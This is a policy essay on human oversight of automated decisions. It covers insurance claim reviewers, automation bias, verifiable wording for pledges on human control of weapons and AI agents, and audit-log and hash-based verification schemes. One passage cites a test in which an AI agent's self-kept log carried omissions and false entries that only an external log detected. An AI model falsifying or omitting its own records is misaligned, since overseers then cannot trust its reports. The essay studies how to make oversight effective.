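Suppose software recommends 300 refusals a day to one reviewer at an insurer, and 15 of them are wrong. She has seven working hours after breaks and meetings, or 84 seconds for each case. Reading a file properly takes ten minutes, so she can read only 42 a day that way. The table compares four ways she might spend the day, assuming she makes no mistakes on the files she reads properly.

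| What she does | Wrong refusals that still go out | Correct refusals she reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms everything | 15 | 0 |
| Spends 84 seconds on each case, catching half the errors but wrongly reversing 5% of the correct refusals | 7 or 8 | About 14 |
| Reads 42 files chosen at random and confirms the rest | About 13 | 0 |
| Reads the 42 most doubtful files, which include 10 of the 15 errors | 5 | 0 |

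If the reviewer spends 84 seconds on each case, she makes about 14 new mistakes while fixing seven or eight of the software's. A reviewer can therefore lower overall accuracy, as the meta-analysis found. She may still do more good than harm, because a wrong refusal can leave a patient without treatment, while a wrong approval costs the insurer money.

Reading the most doubtful files works best, but only if someone can identify them. If the software ranks files by its own confidence, the reviewer will miss the errors it makes with high confidence. Reading all 300 of a day's files properly would take 50 hours, so the insurer would need at least eight reviewers instead of one. An insurer that bought the software to save on staff is unlikely to hire them.

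### What makes oversight effective?

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, not by whether someone was present. To meet that standard, the reviewer needs several things besides permission to say no. European law already requires some of them for high-risk systems.

She needs enough time to decide. Like an officer approving targets, she also needs independent information to compare with the machine's answer, such as from the patient's records or a phone call to the doctor. It also helps if she has to record her own view before she sees the recommendation, as the cadets did. Green, who is otherwise pessimistic, cites experiments in which this step improved people's use of algorithms.

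She also has to be able to disagree without falling behind on her other cases. If she can confirm a refusal with one click but has to fill in a five-minute form to reverse it, each reversal uses up the time for three or four other cases. The insurer could reduce this pressure by checking a sample of her confirmations as closely as her reversals. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly calls oversight "an organisational design problem before it is an interface one".

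Competence means knowing both the subject, such as when a stroke patient can safely go home, and how AI fails. Competence can also fade. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people missed more errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes a recruiting study in which experienced recruiters did worse than novices when both had high-quality AI, a pattern called "falling asleep at the wheel".

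Airports deal with a similar problem by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-rays that security staff watch. An insurer could likewise mix refusals it knows are wrong into the reviewer's queue. She would then have a reason to stay alert, and her employer could measure how many errors she catches. This method works less well where nobody agrees on the right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that hiring has no single accepted standard of fairness, which makes it hard to prove that a machine misled the person overseeing it.

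### Better design, or no duty at all?

Poor oversight may be a reason to improve the reviewer's job rather than abolish it. If no rule required a person to be involved, a patient might find nobody with the power to correct an obvious mistake.

Some designs do help. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool for checking debt cases that a creditor can win because the debtor never responded. The tool cites the case documents so that reviewers can check the evidence themselves. Reviewers who used it were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than unaided reviewers, checked most of the legal requirements 24 to 34 percent faster, and made 62 percent fewer errors about the balance owed. The gain came from helping people check documents, which is easier than deciding whether to trust a prediction about the future.

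Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis supports the same conclusion. People and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, though the researchers caution that this is a correlation. For example, an insurer could have software check the billing codes and the reviewer phone the patient's doctor, instead of asking both to judge the same file.

Green agrees that governments shouldn't simply drop human oversight, but doubts that better design and training can fully fix it. That doubt seems strongest where the software is better at the task and the reviewer sees the same data. Requiring the reviewer's approval may then add little except someone to blame, and the agency would probably do more good by spending the money on testing the software and hearing appeals. Requiring human review is much easier to defend where the reviewer can find out something that isn't in the software's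 data, or has to make a judgment that the software's designers left out.

Green proposes instead that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify the choice in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and win public approval. This would be slow, and the agency might have to repeat the tests whenever the software changed. But it would expose the problem with the 300 refusals before any patient was affected. If reviewers in a trial caught two of the 15 wrong refusals, the agency could not honestly present their approval as a safeguard.

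## Which wording can an outsider verify?

An outsider can verify a pledge if it names an act that either happened or didn't, and if they can get a record of it that the promiser couldn't have changed without being detected. Most pledges about weapons fail this test because words such as "appropriate" let the promiser decide what counts as compliance. The wording that comes closest to passing is mostly in civilian rules, such as the EU's requirement that two people check a face match.

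### What a check needs

To verify a pledge, an outsider has to know what evidence exists, whether she can obtain it, and what in it would show that the pledge was broken. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) adapts a definition from professional auditing, by which a claim is auditable only if it specifies four things before anyone looks at the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

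Zhao's example is a firm whose AI agent emails documents. The firm states that "a person approves every external email" but doesn't define approval or specify where it is recorded. Zhao's rewritten claim is that before the agent sent any email with an attachment outside the firm in March, a signed-in person approved a permission that named the recipient and identified the attachment. Three records can show whether this is true: the agent's log, a server's list of approved permissions, and the mail gateway's list of what left the firm.

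Suppose the gateway shows an email to a press address. The agent's log contains a click on "confirm" in its chat window, but the server holds no permission for that recipient. If the server's list is complete, this one email disproves the claim. Proving the claim takes much more work, because an auditor would have to match every email at the gateway to a permission. If the server has lost an hour of records, the auditor can't judge an email from that hour, and Zhao would call it "undecidable" rather than a breach.

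A pledge that a person approves every weapons strike is also easier to disprove than to prove. One unapproved strike would disprove it, but proving it would require showing that every strike was approved and that none was missing from the count. Zhao invented the firm's records to illustrate the method and has not tested it on a real organisation.

### Eleven pledges compared

The table scores eleven pledges on the seven questions for reading a pledge. A 2 means the public wording gives a definite answer, a 1 means it gives a partial answer, and a 0 means it gives none or leaves the answer to the promiser. "N/s" (not scorable) means public sources don't settle the question.

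Three columns need a more exact scale. For exceptions, a 2 means the pledge allows none or sets firm limits on them. For records, a 2 means an inspector could find out what individual people did. For enforcement, a 2 means a court or regulator can act, and a 1 means only a contract partner, a superior or an auditor can act, or a regulator might be able to.

| Pledge | Whom | Systems | Acts | Human's task | Exceptions | Record | Enforcement |
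|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09: weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Call to Action, The Hague: humans remain responsible for decisions | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Biden–Xi statement: human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI contract: no independent direction of autonomous weapons where other rules require human control | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | n/s | 1 |
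| Google contract, as reported: "not intended for" autonomous weapons without appropriate oversight | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | n/s | 1 |
| Anthropic's former military terms: no lethal autonomous warfare | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| House bill: commanders check AI-generated targets against a source that isn't AI | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | n/s | n/s |
| EU AI Act: two people confirm a biometric match | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
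| UK data law: "meaningful human involvement" | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| US budget office memorandum: oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases" | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI's Control Room: output stops within 35 seconds of a decision to halt | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

These scores involve judgment, and another reader could score several of them a point higher or lower. Adding up each pledge's scores would be misleading, because high scores in other columns can't make up for a zero on the human's task. Five of the eleven pledges, including Directive 3000.09, have a zero in that column.

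### Words that resist checking, and words that allow it

If an officer approved 500 targets in an hour, the Pentagon could call that an appropriate level of judgment for a fast battle, and an auditor would have no standard for disputing it. The directive's rule on time is more useful to the auditor, because a drone that attacks in the 43rd minute has exceeded a commander's written limit of 40 minutes. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) describes the judgment requirement as control by design and the time rule as control in the sense of a "finger on the button".

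The Asser Institute's *Legal Questions Related to the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes the American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon as one "intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected. Because of the word "intended", whether a weapon fits this definition depends on someone's plans. An inspector would need the unit's planning documents to check, and the unit could change its plans after she left.

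Even "select" can be unclear. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) complained that the directive's definition of target selection didn't say what the operator has to do. They asked whether she must move a cursor over the target or can just say "Go" when the system offers only one.

An outsider can verify a promise to act "consistent with applicable law" only to the extent that the law is clear. The law of war does not clearly require a person to approve each attack, so an investigator could prove that nobody approved an attack without showing a breach. "Humans remain responsible" is even harder to disprove, because a commander can be responsible for a strike that nobody approved. A ministry could make the phrase checkable by promising to name the accountable commander within 60 days of any strike that kills civilians.

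Some kinds of wording give an outsider much more to look for, although each has a blind spot:

| Wording | Example | What would show a breach | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named approvers | The EU's two-person check | An arrest after a match that only one person confirmed, where no exception applies | How carefully they looked |
| Counted approvals | A cap of 20 targets an hour per officer (hypothetical) | A twenty-first approval | Whether 20 is slow enough |
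| Time limit | OpenAI's 35-second halt | Model output 40 seconds after the decision | How long the decision took |
| Ban on a type of deployment | The Red Cross's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people | Such a weapon in service, or its wreckage | What a later software update allows |
| Retained logs | The Senate committee's draft rule on target-selection records | A known strike with no log | Events that nobody logged |
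| Reports of waivers | The 30-day rule for US civilian agencies | A waiver that the agency never reported | Systems that the agency reclassified instead |

An outsider can verify little from a log entry that reads only "approved". *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for running AI agents, would record who approved an action, on what authority, what information they saw, what they decided and changed, and when. It also requires a rule for when the approver is unavailable, such as a timeout or a substitute. Without that rule, an approval step can lapse without anyone deciding to drop it.

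Who writes the log matters as much as what is in it. Vendors often advertise "tamper-proof" logs, in which each entry contains a code calculated from the one before, so later edits show up. But these logs can't reveal an event that nobody entered. In Zhao's example, the agent's log passes every check and lists three emails, while the gateway shows four. Zhao also cites a test in *Hearsay* (2026) that planted 28 omissions and false entries in the log an agent's software kept about itself. The chain of codes flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

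Rules on logging don't yet settle what an outsider can verify. Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, but Zhao points out that it doesn't specify which records would prove a particular claim. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for "authorised parties" to be able to reconstruct what an agent did, but a company could meet that standard by authorising only its own staff.

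### How researchers score commitments

Researchers have tried to grade promises systematically, and the wording has been one of their problems. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on subjects such as safety testing, security and public reporting. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits these into 30 yes-or-no questions and scores each company using evidence the company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and question, giving a source and a quotation for each, and the whole team then settled the disagreements.

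The two scorers had agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6 percent, though two people guessing would have agreed on about half. Wang and colleagues say the ambiguous wording was a core source of disagreement. One commitment asked companies to work on "protecting children" without saying how. Meta got the point for working with child-protection groups, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

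Companies met 53 percent of the criteria on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The paper gives the average for that commitment as 17 percent in one place and 23 percent in another, only because Palantir gets zero in the text and full marks in the detailed scores.

A company that scored zero in this study may have kept its promise without publishing anything. Full scores are also weak evidence of whether companies kept their word. Companies averaged 92 percent on marking AI-generated images and audio partly because half of them made no such models and got the points automatically. The study best shows how little outsiders could find out. Wang and colleagues recommend that each commitment state its goal and what evidence would show that a company had met it,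 and suggest a public report after six months.

For governments, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, August 2026) provides a scoring method. Evaluators first fix a cut-off date and a list of a country's official documents, so that they can't add a flattering one later. They then apply 25 criteria, each split into narrower questions scored from 1 to 5, and cite the provision behind every score. If they can't tell whether a rule exists, perhaps for lack of a reliable translation, they mark the question "not scorable" instead of giving it a 1.

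Four of the questions concern human oversight: whether a person must be in the loop for critical decisions, whether the policy defines meaningful human control, how it deals with increasingly autonomous systems, and whether people can override or shut down a system. On the first question, a country gets a 2 for encouraging human oversight, a 3 for requiring a human in the loop for some critical decisions, and a 5 for requiring one for all critical decisions in high-risk uses. The EU's two-person check alone would probably earn a 3.

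Prabhakar and colleagues have not yet scored any country in full. Their one example scores legal force, giving the EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act a 5 and Singapore's voluntary framework a 2. They stress that these scores don't measure which rules are better. Under the default weights, the four oversight questions make up 4 percent of the total, so a country that fell from 5 to 1 on all of them would lose only 0.16 points overall. The researchers advise readers to look at the separate results before the total.

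Because the method grades documents, a well-drafted law that nobody enforces can score higher than an effective informal practice. Strict wording also raises a score more directly than checkable wording does. A country could get a 5 on the first oversight question by requiring a human in every critical decision, even if nobody had to record that the human was there, though it might lose points on other criteria, such as monitoring and measurability.

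### Can inspectors verify human control of weapons?

Arms inspectors usually measure physical things. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, they used a detector to tell missile types apart by the neutrons the missiles gave off. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses this example to argue that AI has no equivalent test. Inspectors can't measure human control of a drone in the same way, because the same aircraft can either wait for approval or choose its own targets.

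Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, thinks that armed forces would find it much too intrusive to let an inspector read the software, and that they could load a different version soon after the inspection. A ban on all armed drones would be far easier to verify, because inspectors can see bomb bays and gun mounts. But around 40 countries already own armed uncrewed aircraft, and Altmann doesn't expect them to give up these weapons soon.

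Gubrud and Altmann therefore proposed checking attacks afterwards, under a treaty that would require a person to choose each target and order each attack. It would work roughly like this:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, her hands on the controls, the commands she gave, and codes that identify her and her commander.
2. A computer turns this record into a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered even one bit of the record. A "glass box", a device whose design is public, stores the hash and the time. The state keeps the record itself.
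3. The station sends the code to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately logs when the weapon fired. The operator's command has to come first.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation regularly collect the codes, which reveal nothing about the fighting.
5. Months later, the inspectors choose some attacks, at random or because they have doubts, and ask for the full records. If a record still produces the same code, nobody has changed it.

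Altmann suggests that doubts about human control might arise if a weapon reacted faster than a person could, or if a swarm split into more independent groups than the available operators could control. The extra cost of keeping records should be small, because armed forces already routinely record remote-controlled attacks.

The scheme deals with part of the secrecy problem. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) notes that states are reluctant to reveal the full scope of their military capabilities, and the scheme lets a state keep its video private until it no longer matters to the fighting. Even then, the video could show an enemy how well a camera works at night. Gubrud and Altmann would let the state reveal only selected details. That would require a separate code for each part of the record, because a code for the whole file can't confirm a part of it.

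It also avoids the problem of changeable software, because inspectors examine attacks instead of programs. A state could still cheat by flying unregistered drones or by having an operator pretend to choose a target that software had already picked. The codes show only that nobody changed the record later, so they would not expose a record that was false when it was made. Altmann accepts that researchers still need to study cheating systematically.

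Jamming is another difficulty. If a drone loses contact just before it strikes, as drones often do in Ukraine, the code from the control station may never reach it. The resulting gap in its records could look the same as one left by an attack without human control. Altmann proposes that weapons that destroy themselves on impact send their data back before the attack, but this also requires a working link.

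A rule strict enough for outsiders to check may be too strict for some weapons. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) warn that a single demanding protocol for all autonomous weapons may be inadequate, because milder control could be enough for some defences against incoming rockets. Gubrud and Altmann exempt such defences if people supervise them and there is no time for a human decision. Each exemption makes the rule more reasonable but gives states another boundary to argue over. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) lists clear lines among the conditions that help arms control succeed.

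No organisation exists to collect the codes, and the UN conference in November left any future instrument with "no settled legal status", as Løvold put it. Inspectors may not get to use their powers even when a treaty grants them. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows one member to demand an inspection of another at short notice, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports that no such inspection has ever taken place.

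States keep some promises that nobody inspects. Gubrud and Altmann give the ban on blinding lasers as an example, and note that a network of private groups does much of the monitoring for the landmine ban. Those groups can look for mines and victims, but a crater doesn't show whether anyone approved the strike. A government that wanted people to believe its pledge could start without a treaty. Altmann suggests giving the codes to a trusted intermediary, who could later confirm that a published recording was genuine.

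### Rewriting a vague pledge

The fictional housing ministry introduced earlier promised to "keep a human in the loop for all important AI decisions, except in urgent cases". It could make that promise checkable in three steps, each of which would require it to give something up.

The first step is to state what has to happen: "No refusal of rent assistance and no eviction notice that draws on a software score will go out until a named caseworker has approved it." With this wording, the Ministry can no longer decide case by case what is "important", and everyone can see that it has left out fraud flags. The extra work depends on how seriously the Ministry takes the approvals. For 15,000 letters a quarter, a ten-second click on each takes about 42 hours, while ten minutes on each takes 2,500 hours, or about five full-time caseworkers.

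Next, the Ministry promises evidence: "We will record who approved each letter, when they opened the file and when they approved it, and will give tenants their own records on request. The contractor that posts the letters will keep a separate list." With the contractor's list, the Ministry can't hide an unapproved letter by leaving it out of its log. Storing the records costs some money, but the legal risk to the Ministry is larger, because a tenant whose caseworker spent ten seconds on her file can now show that to a tribunal.

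The last step is to specify who checks, what counts as a breach and how exceptions work: "Every quarter the national auditor will compare the two lists and publish the results. Any letter without prior approval is a breach, unless the minister has suspended this rule by a public notice, which lasts no more than 14 days." The Ministry then can't keep bad results private. The minister can still suspend the rule by calling a housing shortage urgent, but has to issue a new public notice every 14 days to keep it suspended.

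Suppose the auditor finds that 14,970 of the 15,000 letters had prior approval. Of the other 30, 18 went out during a suspension and don't count as breaches, so the Ministry broke its promise 12 times. Nobody could have counted these breaches under the original wording. The auditor also reports publicly that the typical caseworker had the file open for 11 seconds and that caseworkers reversed 60 of the software's recommendations, or 0.4 percent.

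### Does checkable wording reward box-ticking?

The main objection to this kind of wording is that a promise can be kept without a real review. The Ministry kept its promise for all but 12 letters, but the 11 seconds show that most tenants didn't get one. A promise about what is easy to record can also draw attention away from what matters more. OpenAI's 35-second figure, for example, draws attention away from the time it takes to decide. Zhao concedes that no record shows what an approver understood.

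Vague wording doesn't prevent empty approvals, though. Under the original pledge, caseworkers could have spent the same 11 seconds on each file, and the Ministry could have called that "a human in the loop" without anyone learning the figure. The rewritten pledge gives a tenant group or a newspaper grounds for complaint.

The Ministry could promise a result as well as a procedure. The auditor could plant known errors in the queue, as airports do with images of fake weapons, and publish how many the caseworkers caught. A target for reversals would be a mistake, because caseworkers could meet it by reversing correct decisions.

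More seriously, organisations might promise less if outsiders can check their promises. Zhao's rewritten claim covers only emails with attachments and allows one approval per batch. A cautious ministry might promise human approval only for evictions, where it already has enough staff. A broader promise might change how officials behave even if nobody can verify it, and narrowing it would lose that benefit.

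A pledge can combine a flexible standard with a checkable minimum. Some duties need flexible wording because nobody can list every case in advance. The Pentagon, for example, could keep "appropriate levels of human judgment" as its general standard and add a minimum for attacks on people. An inspector general could check compliance with that minimum if the approving officer's name had to stay on file for ten years.
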